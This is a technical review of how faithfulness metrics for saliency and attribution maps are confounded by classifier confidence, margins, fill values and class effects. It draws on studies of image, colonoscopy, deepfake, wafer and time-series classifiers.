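Tomsett and colleagues split the images by confidence once, for a test that masks the least relevant pixels first. Gradient × input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so this test removes those pixels first. Both methods did worse than random masking over all images, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less. Saturation may explain part of the difference. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. Saturation does not explain why the two methods did worse than random on the full set.

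### Other explanations

Some images may be hard to explain. If every method produces a poor map for a cluttered photograph and a good one for a plain photograph, the methods' scores will rise and fall together, and the metric will be correctly reflecting the quality of the maps. Sample sensitivity would also produce a high inter-method correlation, so the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

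The class of the image also affected every metric. Frog images generally had larger drops than other classes, whether the most or the least relevant pixels were masked first, which suggests they were more sensitive to masking. But they also scored better on the single-pixel correlation, which depends on the pattern of drops across pixels and not on their overall size, so their saliency maps may have been better as well. Tomsett and colleagues did not determine the cause.

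The correlation could also be higher because the methods are similar. Three of the four use gradients or closely related calculations, and similar maps of the same image will receive similar scores. Small differences between the maps would then decide the ranking on each image, which would keep alpha low. The scores would still have to vary between images, but differences in quality could cause that.

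Finally, the damage from masking may affect the network's output more in some images than in others. For example, a few pixels of random colour stand out more against a clear sky than against gravel. This would be a true image effect, but correcting for the margin would not remove it.

### Later studies

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues repeated the alpha analysis on eight image datasets with more than a dozen metrics. Most metrics again had low alphas. The rankings were generally most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST, two collections of small greyscale images of digits and clothing. In a pilot study on 64 ImageNet photographs, described in the 2022 preprint, Gevaert and colleagues discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3, a much more lenient threshold than 0.65.

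They recorded logits, which do not saturate, so converting logits into probabilities cannot be the only reason that the methods' ranking varies from image to image. They also found that the choice of fill generally made little difference to alpha, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment. They did not report inter-method correlations, so their results do not show whether the image effect persists in logits.

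Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, a method that DeepSHAP builds on and that takes less compute. They counted the images on which each scored better. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 percent of images for most metrics, so someone who chose it for its higher average would still have the lower-scoring map on the other 20 to 40 percent. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost every metric.

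Changing how the network is trained can raise alpha. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) trained networks on partly masked images, which makes masked inputs more familiar, and used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Focal loss tends to make networks less confident, so a higher alpha would fit the idea that saturation disrupts rankings. But the training also changes what the network learns, and therefore the maps, so reduced saturation may not be the cause.

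### A metric without masking

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, computed both statistics for metrics that do not use masking. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and asked each method to explain the target class. Their precision metric is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. This score does not depend on the size of the drop under masking, although the margin may still affect the maps.

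Precision on mosaics of cats and sports cars showed the opposite pattern to AOPC. For eight methods explaining a ResNet50 network, precision had an alpha of 0.88, meaning that the ranking of the methods was largely the same from mosaic to mosaic. Most inter-method correlations were close to zero, and the highest was 0.54, so the mosaics that were easy for one method were not consistently easy for the others.

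On 10,000 mosaics covering all of ImageNet, the alpha of precision was 0.71. For the four methods that also give negative scores, the alphas of all seven metrics ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, and correlations between methods were again mostly weak. For a second network, VGG11, the alpha of precision was lower, at 0.56.

These results show that saliency scores do not always have low alphas and high inter-method correlations. They are consistent with masking causing the image effect, but the two studies also used different networks, images and attribution methods, any of which could explain the different results.

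A third set of mosaics supports the rival explanation. It combined two similar breeds, Bernese mountain dogs and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which Fresz and colleagues expected the networks to confuse. For ResNet50, the alpha of precision fell to 0.25, while some correlations between methods came close to 1. The highest was between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two versions of one method, but they also report high correlations involving SHAP. They suggest that some methods fail together when the network cannot distinguish the classes. Low alpha and high correlation can therefore occur without masking, when the images are hard for several methods at once.

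### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A metric can rank methods consistently but wrongly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the edge detector ranked high on many images when the least relevant pixels were perturbed first, and this consistency raised alpha slightly.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested six faithfulness metrics with three dummy maps: random scores, an edge detector and a bright spot at the centre of the image. They compared the dummies with nine real methods on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the six metrics ranked all three dummies badly on every network and dataset. Two masking metrics gave the random map a good average rank on ResNet50.

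The most recent work has mainly repeated a third check from the 2019 study, whether different metrics agree. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness metric and several others, while two further metrics correlated with none. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two measures of faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Neither result shows how much of a score comes from the image.

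*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) covers 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics, and its 378,000 published scores could help answer that question. Anyone could use them to compute both statistics on a much larger scale and, with the classifiers' logits, to measure how closely the scores follow the margin. The scores could not show whether low-scoring images have worse explanations, because the true quality of the maps is unknown. Measuring how much of the variance is due to quality and how much to the input requires explanations whose relative quality is known in advance.

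## Colonoscopy and deepfake detectors: scores that follow the classifier's confidence

Researchers who lack explanations of known quality have looked for other ways to stop the classifier's confidence from distorting their comparisons. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) argues that faithfulness tests take too little account of the model's confidence in its original prediction. Several studies from 2026 deal with the problem by selecting images, changing the metric or choosing which probability to record. Each of these controls removes only some of the differences between inputs.

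### Colonoscopy images selected by score

In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained networks to tell whether a colonoscopy image shows a polyp. They wanted to know whether a heatmap is trustworthy when it appears next to a high score. Before training, they set aside 1,000 polyp images, each with an outline of the polyp. They then selected the 172 that their main network scored at 0.90 or above.

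The score is σ(z/T), where z is the logit for "polyp" minus the logit for "no polyp", and T = 0.829 is a constant fitted to make the probabilities match the observed frequencies. A score of 0.90 therefore corresponds to z = 0.829 × ln 9, or about 1.82. Selecting by score is the same as selecting by margin, and every selected image is at least 1.82 logits from the decision boundary, on the "polyp" side.

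Most of the 1,000 images scored much lower, 761 of them below 0.80, because they all showed ordinary polyps and the network had seen few of those in training. Doctors had lifted 702 of the 721 training polyps and stained them with dye. On a separate test set, the network recognised 98 percent of the dyed polyps but only two of the six ordinary ones.

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco explained each image with five kinds of class activation map, a heatmap computed from the features in the network's last convolutional block. They replaced the highest-scoring 20 percent of pixels with an average colour and recorded how far the "polyp" logit fell. For comparison, they also deleted 20 percent of the pixels at random, 20 times per image. The last column below is derived from the other two.

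| Pixels deleted | Logit drop, 172 high-score images | Logit drop, all 1,000 images | Implied drop, other 828 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 | −0.59 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.518 | −0.600 | −0.83 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 | 0.04 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 | −0.58 |
| Random | 1.906 | 0.562 | 0.28 |

On the high-score images, deleting the highlighted pixels lowered the polyp logit for all five methods, but deleting random pixels lowered it even more. The five drops alone therefore don't show that the methods found evidence the network relied on. Averaged over all 1,000 images, deleting the highlighted pixels lowered the logit only for HiResCAM and raised it for the other four methods.

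### Why almost any deletion lowers a high score

Saturation cannot explain this pattern, because Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco recorded logits. Saturation would in any case have made the drops smaller for images the classifier was confident about.

A more likely reason is that high-score images contain more evidence to remove. Suppose an additive classifier has a fixed contribution of −2. In a high-score image, three regions contribute 3, 2 and 1, so the logit is 4. In a low-score image, the regions contribute 1, −1 and −1, so the logit is −3. Deleting one region at random lowers the high-score image's logit by 2 on average and raises the low-score image's logit by 1/3 on average. Images selected for high scores tend to be ones in which most regions raise the logit. Deleting almost any region from such an image lowers the logit, so a drop is weak evidence that a map highlights the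 most important regions.

The selection also changed what the maps had to explain. The test always recorded the "polyp" logit, even on images where the network predicted no polyp. Those images may have contained little evidence of a polyp for the maps to highlight.

The maps may also have been better on the selected images. The highest point of the HiResCAM map fell outside the polyp in 5.8 percent of the high-score images and in 40.2 percent of all images. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 50.6 and 76.4 percent. A random heatmap had 15.4 percent of its weight inside the polyp outline in both samples, so the polyps filled about the same share of the frame and their size does not explain the difference. The network probably failed to detect many polyps in the low-score images, in which case a faithful map would not point to them. More evidence, a different prediction and better maps could each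 produce larger drops on the 172 images, and the study's results cannot separate their effects.

Random deletion is also a flawed baseline because it leaves different masking artifacts from deletion guided by a class activation map. Randomly chosen pixels are presumably scattered over the whole frame, so deleting them puts speckle everywhere, including on the polyp. A class activation map usually highlights one or two compact areas, and deleting those leaves flat patches with sharp edges. The larger drop from random deletion therefore does not prove that the maps are worse than chance. To this network, a flat greyish patch on pink tissue might even look like dyed tissue, which appeared in all 18 of its false alarms on the test set. That would explain why deleting highlighted areas raised the "polyp" logit, although nobody has tested it.

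The order of the five methods was much more stable than the size or sign of their drops. HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM swapped first and second place between the samples, with only a small gap between them on the high-score images, and the other three kept their places. Within each sample, all five methods explained the same images, so most of the effects of selecting those images were common to all of them.

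Comparing networks is harder. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained nine, using three architectures with three random seeds each, and the number of images scoring at least 0.90 ranged from 38 to 356 across them. Testing each network on its own high-score images keeps the minimum margin the same but changes the images, while the margins vary if all nine are tested on the 172 images selected by the main network. HiResCAM's peak missed the polyp in 0 to 94.7 percent of images across networks on their own selections, but in 2.3 to 65.7 percent on the fixed set.

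### Deepfake detectors in reverse order

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Md Anas Biswas studied detectors, which are networks that output the probability that a video frame is fake. The fakes came from many programs, called generators, and a detector could be good at spotting fakes from one generator and useless on those from another. Biswas measured a detector's competence on each generator as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real frame. A competence of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main detector's competence ranged from 0.43 to 0.95 across generators.

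Biswas asked whether Grad-CAM maps are more faithful when the detector is more competent. In the first analysis, which used deletion curves, they appeared less faithful. The average score before masking correlated with competence at 0.998, and fakes that the detector recognised well started close to 1, where the probability is saturated.

Biswas attributes the reversal to this saturation. The starting height of the curves could also have contributed, as it did in the pedestrian study. If a detector gives a fake a probability of 0.25 and masking never raises it, the deletion curve averages at most 0.25 even for a useless map. Lower is better on this test, so the useless map scores much better than the far input's perfect map, which averages 0.728.

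### Ranking the effects of single patches

To avoid the problem, Biswas replaced the deletion curve with a rank correlation:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 8 by 8 patches.
2. Record the importance that Grad-CAM gives each patch.
3. Remove one patch at a time from the intact image and record the change in the probability of "fake".
4. Rank the 64 patches by importance and by effect, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

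By this measure, faithfulness rose with the detector's competence, with a correlation of 0.94 across 20 generators. Patches with higher Grad-CAM importance had larger effects for generators the detector handled well, such as SimSwap, but importance and effect were unrelated for those it handled badly, such as PixArt.

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses a similar measure, correlating the importance of short windows of an electrical signal with the drop from masking each window alone. The paper warns that this may favour attribution methods that build their maps by masking windows the same way. The deepfake study avoids that bias because it uses Grad-CAM, which does not mask anything.

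Biswas states that the saturation confound cannot arise "by construction". Results from the small classifier support this for the sigmoid curve. Removing the regions worth 3, 2 and 1 one at a time lowers the near input's probability by 0.612, 0.462 and 0.231, and the far input's by 0.045, 0.016 and 0.004. The far input's drops are much smaller, but their order is the same, so the perfect map has a correlation of 1 on both inputs.

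The result holds for any classifier with two classes. Every patch is removed from the same intact image, so the starting margin m is the same for all patches. Whatever the value of m, the drop σ(m) − σ(m − d) increases with the amount of evidence removed, d. Ranking patches by drop in probability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by drop in logits. This also applies to deep networks, because the argument concerns only the final conversion from logits to probabilities.

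### Ties, noise and averages

The argument assumes that the probabilities are exact. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a commercial decision model that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. For 728 of 1,000 requests in Portuguese, the model returned 1.00, which stands for any probability of 0.995 or more. If a perturbation lowered one of these probabilities but not below 0.995, its recorded effect would be zero.

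Suppose an input to the small classifier has a logit of 8 and the probabilities are rounded in this way. Removing the region worth 3 lowers the recorded probability from 1.00 to 0.99, while removing either of the others leaves it at 1.00. The two weaker regions are therefore tied, and the perfect map's correlation falls from 1 to 0.87. A map that swaps those two regions should have a correlation of 0.5, but it also gets 0.87, so the test can no longer distinguish it from the perfect map.

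With a logit of 9, no single removal changes the recorded probability. The correlation is then undefined because both quantities must vary, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* specifies for a closely related metric. Researchers have to drop these images, on which the classifier is most confident, or assign them an arbitrary score. With standard single-precision numbers, the problem arises only at logits of about 17, so ties were probably much rarer in the deepfake study than in this example.

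Noise in the recorded probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose each recorded drop has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. On the near input, the drops for the regions worth 2 and 1 differ by 0.231, and the errors almost never reverse their order. On the far input, the drops differ by 0.011, and the errors reverse their order about 34 percent of the time. This applies to errors that enter after the sigmoid. The sigmoid shrinks errors in the logits along with the effects, so they do no extra harm when the output is saturated.

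Averaging can also break the rule. Suppose the tester masks patches with random colours and averages the drop in probability over many colours before ranking the patches. Removing patch A always lowers the logit by 2. Removing patch B lowers it by 4 with half of the colours and by nothing with the rest, so its average is also 2. A has the larger average drop in probability on the near input (0.462 against 0.342), but B has the larger one on the far input (0.058 against 0.016). The order again depends on the margin, even though the tester uses only ranks.

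A rank correlation also gives a lot of weight to patches that hardly matter. If only eight of the 64 patches affect the output appreciably, a map that ranks those eight first in the correct order and the other 56 at random would have an average correlation of only 0.33. Saturation makes this worse when it pushes more of the effects below the level of rounding or noise.

These weaknesses would mostly lower the scores of confident detectors, but Biswas found higher scores for them. Saturation is therefore unlikely to have created the trend and may have hidden part of it. But the data cannot show that the patch-rank measure is independent of the starting score. If the correlations of 0.998 and 0.94 come from the same 20 generators, the correlation between the two must lie between 0.92 and 0.96. Competence and starting score are too closely linked to separate by comparing generators. Comparing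 fakes with the same starting score from different generators would be more informative.

The starting score could also affect the result in another way. When a detector mistakes a fake frame for a real one, it may have found almost no evidence of fakery. Grad-CAM keeps only the evidence in favour of the class it explains, so its map for "fake" may be almost blank or arbitrary. A low correlation would then correctly indicate that the map does not describe how the detector works, but the cause would be the choice of class to explain. The same method might give a good map of the evidence for "real".

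### Images that every model classifies correctly

A common precaution is to exclude inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Soft-CAM* (2025), for example, measures faithfulness only on correctly classified medical images and records each drop relative to the starting confidence. Neither step removes the effect of the margin. If the true answer is "yes", the small classifier gets both inputs right, but dividing the average height of the perfect map's deletion curve by the starting probability still gives 0.066 for the near input and 0.730 for the far one.

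Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used a stricter version of this control to compare models. They trained four networks to recognise nine patterns on maps that mark the defective chips on semiconductor wafers. They explained three of the networks with Grad-CAM and the fourth, a small vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, with Attention Rollout. Attention Rollout traces how information from each image patch reaches the output through the attention layers.

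ViT-Tiny had by far the best deletion scores but was the least accurate by one of the study's main measures. Its average F1 score was 0.747, against about 0.85 for the two convolutional networks. A weak classifier might rely on a few simple features, which would make its decisions easier to explain. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 140 of 198 test images that all four networks classified correctly.

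| Network and method | Deletion area, all 198 images | Deletion area, 140 images | Deletion area, random order, 198 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.480 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.508 |

The scores hardly changed, and Jia and colleagues conclude that differences in accuracy do not explain the gap. The restriction ensures that all the networks predict the same class for each image, so their maps explain the same decision, but the networks can still differ in confidence. With nine classes, a correct prediction can have a probability of 0.999 or barely above one ninth. Images that the weakest network gets right may also be especially easy for the others, so the restriction could even increase the difference in margins.

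The random-deletion results are better evidence against a difference in confidence. When Jia and colleagues deleted pixels in random order, all four networks had similar deletion areas, between 0.475 and 0.508. If ViT-Tiny had been much closer to the decision boundary, its probability would probably have fallen sooner under random deletion too. Its advantage appeared only when the deletion order came from Attention Rollout, so a difference in distance to the boundary is unlikely to account for most of it.

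The advantage depended on the fill. Jia and colleagues had set deleted pixels to zero, which on these maps means background. When they used a blurred copy of the image instead, ResNet18 scored best, at 0.559, and ViT-Tiny scored 0.693. Using only correctly classified images cannot correct for this, because every image is still filled the same way.

It also leaves large differences between classes. For DenseNet121, the average deletion area was 0.151 on wafers covered almost entirely in defects and 0.873 on wafers with no defect pattern. Deleting parts of a defect-free wafer does not create a defect, so the network's output may change little, whatever the map. The class mix was the same for all four networks, so these differences do not bias the comparison between them, but they would bias a comparison between two groups of wafers with different class mixes, even if every wafer were correctly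 classified.

Matching inputs by their starting output, as Florez-Zela did with pedestrian detections, controls for confidence more directly. Florez-Zela computed and tested the maps on a crop around each pedestrian. Among the least confident third of detections, the deletion area was almost unrelated to the detector's confidence on the full frame, but it correlated with the detector's response to the crop at 0.73 and 0.80. Matching on full-frame confidence would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

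With more than two classes, the same starting probability can give different margins. If a wafer classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.7, its margin is 0.85 when one other class has the remaining 0.3, and 2.93 when the other eight classes share it equally.

### The predicted class or the true class

When a classifier is wrong, the tester has to decide whether to record the probability of the predicted class or the correct class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) lists this among the choices that can affect the outcome of a masking test, but does not compare the two options. The paper's classifier sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". It was right on 57 percent of 116 test scans, so the choice would matter for about 50 of them.

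Suppose the logits for a malignant scan are 2 for "benign", 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "no lesion". The classifier wrongly predicts "benign", with a probability of 0.665. A correct map of that prediction highlights a region that contributes 2 to the "benign" logit. Masking the region lowers the probability of "benign" by 0.453 and raises that of "malignant" by 0.331. If the score is the drop in probability, the same map scores 0.453 when the tester records the predicted class and −0.331 when the tester records the true one.

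Recording the predicted class tests the decision the classifier made. The margin is then never negative, but two models may predict different classes for the same image, so their scores would describe different decisions. Recording the true class gives every model the same target. However, the true class of a misclassified image starts at a probability of 0.5 or below, because another class has at least as much probability. This limits how far the probability can fall, and the deletion curve starts lower. The colonoscopy study recorded the true class on all 1,000 images, which probably contributed to the negative drops.

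The map should explain the same class whose score the tester records. Poolpol and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. They made class-independent versions of several methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random masking. They also changed how these versions handle negative evidence, so the mismatch between map and class may not account for the whole increase.

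Those results come from masking within the network's attention layers, which removes a patch from the calculation without filling it with another value. When Poolpol and colleagues instead filled patches with a value darker than anything in the scans, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random masking scored 0.355. They average the results over the three classes, so a classifier that gave every masked scan the same output would score exactly one third. The dark patches had apparently disrupted the classifier so much that it hardly mattered which patches the tester chose, and matching the scans by confidence would not have helped.

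Restricting the test to correctly classified scans would make the predicted and true classes the same. It would also discard about 50 of this study's 116 scans, the ones where a doctor might want to know what misled the classifier.

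## Time series: masking that affects one class more than another

Masking may barely affect a classifier's output for one class, no matter how good the map is, as with the defect-free wafers. Two 2025 studies found this problem in time series, such as sensor recordings.

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two types of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public datasets. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings with and without signs of a fault, Wafer is a two-class dataset for detecting anomalies, and ElectricDevices has seven classes. They then used five methods to explain the predictions for 300 test series per class. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP use the gradient of the output, while Feature Occlusion masks parts of the series and measures how the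 output changes.

### The degradation score

To score the maps, they masked every series twice, once starting with the most important time steps and once with the least important. They masked 2 percent of the steps at a time, stopped at half the series, and recorded the probability p each time. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

DS = (1/N) × Σ [pₖ(least important first) − pₖ(most important first)], summed over k = 1, …, N.

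The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive for a good map and zero when the order made no difference, while a negative score suggests that the map ranks the steps backwards.

The starting probability cancels out, so the degradation score equals the map's AOPC minus the AOPC of the same map reversed. The margin still affects the score. For a perfect map, the score is the gap between the best and worst masking orders, and in the small classifier this gap was nearly twice as large on the near input as on the far one.

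Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced the score for images in *Restricting the Flow*. Before computing it, they rescaled the probabilities using the network's average output on fully masked images. Baer and colleagues leave out this step, but including it would not have removed a difference between classes, because it multiplies every score in the dataset by the same number.

### One class near zero

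On FordB, with InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, the scores of class 0 stayed close to zero under all six main fills, while the scores of class 1 varied widely and were much higher on average. The fills were zero, a local average, two kinds of random noise, the value with its sign flipped, and the series' maximum minus the value.

To measure such differences, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score:

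adjusted score = average DS − α × Δ.

With two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between their average scores. The weight α can be anything from 0 to 1, and they set it to 1. If the classes are also the same size, the adjusted score, which is the overall average minus Δ, is exactly the lower class average, so we can work out both class averages from the published averages and adjusted scores. The table does this for FordA, with InceptionTime and zero as the fill.

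| Attribution method | Average | Adjusted | One class | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 | 0.000 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| Gradients | −0.096 | −0.197 | −0.197 | 0.005 |

For every method, one class has an average score within 0.005 of zero, so the five methods differ almost entirely in their scores on the other class. On FordB, Baer and colleagues saw the same pattern in the full distributions. Class 1 had high scores under the better methods and mostly negative scores under the worse ones, while class 0 stayed near zero. If the near-zero scores for class 0 simply reflected poor maps, at least the clearly reversed maps should have produced negative scores there too.

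They also found that the fills with the best averages often had the largest class gaps. When one class scores zero, this follows from arithmetic, because the average is half the other class's score and the gap is the full score. With Feature Occlusion on FordA, filling with zeros gives the two classes average scores of 0.411 and −0.001, while uniform random noise gives 0.038 and 0.000, so choosing the fill with the higher overall average also means choosing the one with the larger gap.

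The penalty Δ is less informative with more classes, where it is half the average difference over all pairs of classes. Suppose six of seven classes score 0.35 and the seventh scores zero. The average is 0.30 and the penalty only 0.05, so the adjusted score is still 0.25 even though the test failed on one class. Baer and colleagues warn that the penalty may understate the effect on ElectricDevices for this reason. The penalty also lowers the score for any gap between classes, even if the maps of one class really are worse.

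### A fully masked series still gets a prediction

A classifier must assign a class to every input, even a fully masked one. If masked values are replaced with a constant such as zero, every fully masked series is the same flat line, so a given network always predicts the same class for it. Series that started in the other class must therefore cross the decision boundary at some point during masking, regardless of the map used to choose what to mask, while series that started in the flat line's class may never cross it.

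The small classifier shows how large the resulting difference can be. With a fixed contribution of −2, it gives "no" a probability of 0.881 when the input is fully masked. The regions of a "yes" input contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the logit, and those of a "no" input contribute −3, −2 and −1. The table gives the probability of each input's original class as its regions are masked according to a perfect map.

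| Regions masked | "Yes" input, most important first | "Yes" input, least important first | "No" input, most important first | "No" input, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Two | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Three | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The degradation score is 0.228 for the "yes" input and 0.016 for the "no" input, although the regions are equally strong and both maps are perfect.

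Part of the difference comes from the starting margins, which are 4 for the "yes" input and 8 for the "no" input, but matching them does not solve the problem. If the "no" input's regions contribute only −1, −0.67 and −0.33, it also starts with a margin of 4, but its score is still only 0.021. This is because the score also depends on where masking ends. Masking removes 6 units of evidence from the "yes" input, which crosses the boundary, but only 2 from the "no" input, which stays on its original side.

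Older results on the Ford datasets fit this account. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, masked more and more of each series until the predicted class changed, and counted the series that flipped. Nine of their 16 fills changed single time steps. With those nine, six of the seven attribution methods flipped between 1,743 and 1,746 of the 3,601 FordA training series. The smaller class contains 48.7 percent of these series, or about 1,754. The close match suggests that nearly all the flips were in one class. If so, the count mostly measures the size of that class and is little evidence about the maps.

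The nine fills included zeros, random values and values far above or below the normal range. They all gave nearly the same count, which makes it less likely that the network associated one particular value with one class. For FordB, Schlegel and Keim suspect that their network learned to recognise one class and assigns everything else to the other.

But series of the favoured class can flip too. When Schlegel and Keim used KernelSHAP maps to set whole stretches of the FordB series to zero, 3,472 of 3,636 series flipped. A deep network can assign a partly masked series to a different class even if it would return the fully masked series to its original class.

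The same thing happens in text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) compares a classifier's output on a full text with its output on an empty one. In one of its datasets, comments are labelled as personal attacks or not. The passages people had marked as the reason for a "no attack" label had high sufficiency scores even when they were short or empty. But they were barely more informative than an empty text, presumably because the classifier already predicts "no attack" when given one.

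### Synthetic series with a known pattern

For their second study, reported in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 steps. Each series was random noise with a pattern added in one window, and a correct map should highlight that window. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or an upward trend. In four datasets it was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in four others it was twice as long (60 steps instead of 30).

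They explained ResNet and InceptionTime networks with Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion. For the degradation score, they masked as many steps as the window contains and filled them with zeros or noise.

The ground-truth score measures whether a map ranks the steps in the window above the rest. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of the steps so far that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the window's share of the series, which is larger for longer patterns. Baer and colleagues therefore rescale it:

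AUC-PR′ = (area − window share)/(1 − window share).

A random map then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. An area of 0.64 becomes a score of 0.40 for a 60-step window and 0.55 for a 30-step window.

Class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, had the higher ground-truth score on seven of the eight datasets, but class 0 had the higher degradation score on six. On five datasets, the class with the higher ground-truth score had the lower degradation score. The same class was higher on both scores in the two level-shift datasets, where both scores were low, and in the dataset with short and long pulses. Even within a single class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a high degradation score was weak evidence that a map had highlighted the window.

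### A reversal between networks

The detailed results contain a clue that is missing from the averages. The table gives both scores for the dataset with weak trends (class 0) and strong trends (class 1). The degradation score uses zero as the fill value.

| Network and method | Ground truth, class 0 | Ground truth, class 1 | DS, class 0 | DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Gradients | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.634 | −0.199 |
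| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.446 | 0.051 |
| ResNet, Feature Occlusion | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.336 | 0.085 |
| InceptionTime, Gradients | 0.345 | 0.528 | 0.207 | 0.426 |
| InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients | 0.451 | 0.588 | −0.011 | 0.718 |
| InceptionTime, Feature Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.627 |

Under every method, class 0 has the higher degradation score with ResNet and class 1 has the higher score with InceptionTime. The ground-truth score is never higher for class 0 in either network. Among the six datasets with pulses, waves or trends, class 0 has the higher average degradation score on all six with ResNet but on only two with InceptionTime.

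The data and the fill are the same for both networks, so neither alone can explain the reversal. It would occur if ResNet assigned heavily masked series to class 1 and InceptionTime assigned them to class 0. ResNet's assignment would be surprising, because removing a strong trend should make a series look more like one with a weak trend. Running each network on a flat series would be a quick first check.

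Baer and colleagues do not report that check, and neither study measured margins. They showed that the scores differ by class and that the degradation score often disagrees with the ground truth. In the first study, they proposed that networks learn to associate certain fill values with certain classes, which is close to the explanation given here, but they did not test this proposal directly. In the second, because the ground-truth score also differs by class, they concluded that attribution methods really perform differently across classes. They also concluded that masking and ground truth measure different aspects of a map.

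The second study rules out a classifier bias towards one class because, with one exception, the classifiers were highly accurate. This argument is weak because accuracy on intact series cannot be used to infer the prediction for a masked one. Even a network that classifies every intact series correctly must assign the flat series to one class or the other.

### Other possible causes

The classes may also differ in how their evidence is spread over time. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) found higher masking scores for FordA recordings with a fault symptom than for those without one. They attribute this to the network needing fewer time steps to detect a symptom.

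The small classifier shows that this could produce a large gap even when the margins are equal. If one region of the "yes" input contributes all 6 units, a perfect map has a degradation score of 0.575. If three regions contribute 2 each, the order of masking makes no difference and the score is 0. Both inputs start with a margin of 4 and end with the same prediction.

Masking artifacts are another possibility. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warned that a zero can itself indicate an anomaly. Šimić and colleagues saw unsuitable fills push a probability from 1 to 0 after very little masking, whichever time steps they masked. Some of the results on Wafer look like such an artifact. With InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, the class averages are 0.540 and 0.016 with a zero fill, but 0.011 and −0.419 with Gaussian noise. The maps are the same in both tests,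 so changing the fill alone lowered at least one class's average by more than 0.4.

The ground-truth score could also misrepresent what the networks used. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such series, warns that networks can exploit differences between classes in the overall statistics of the signal. The second study may contain such a difference, because it standardised the series after adding the pattern. If each series was rescaled separately, a stronger pattern would leave weaker noise outside the window. For the level shifts of different strength, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. If a network used this difference, a faithful map would highlight steps outside the window and receive a low ground-truth score.

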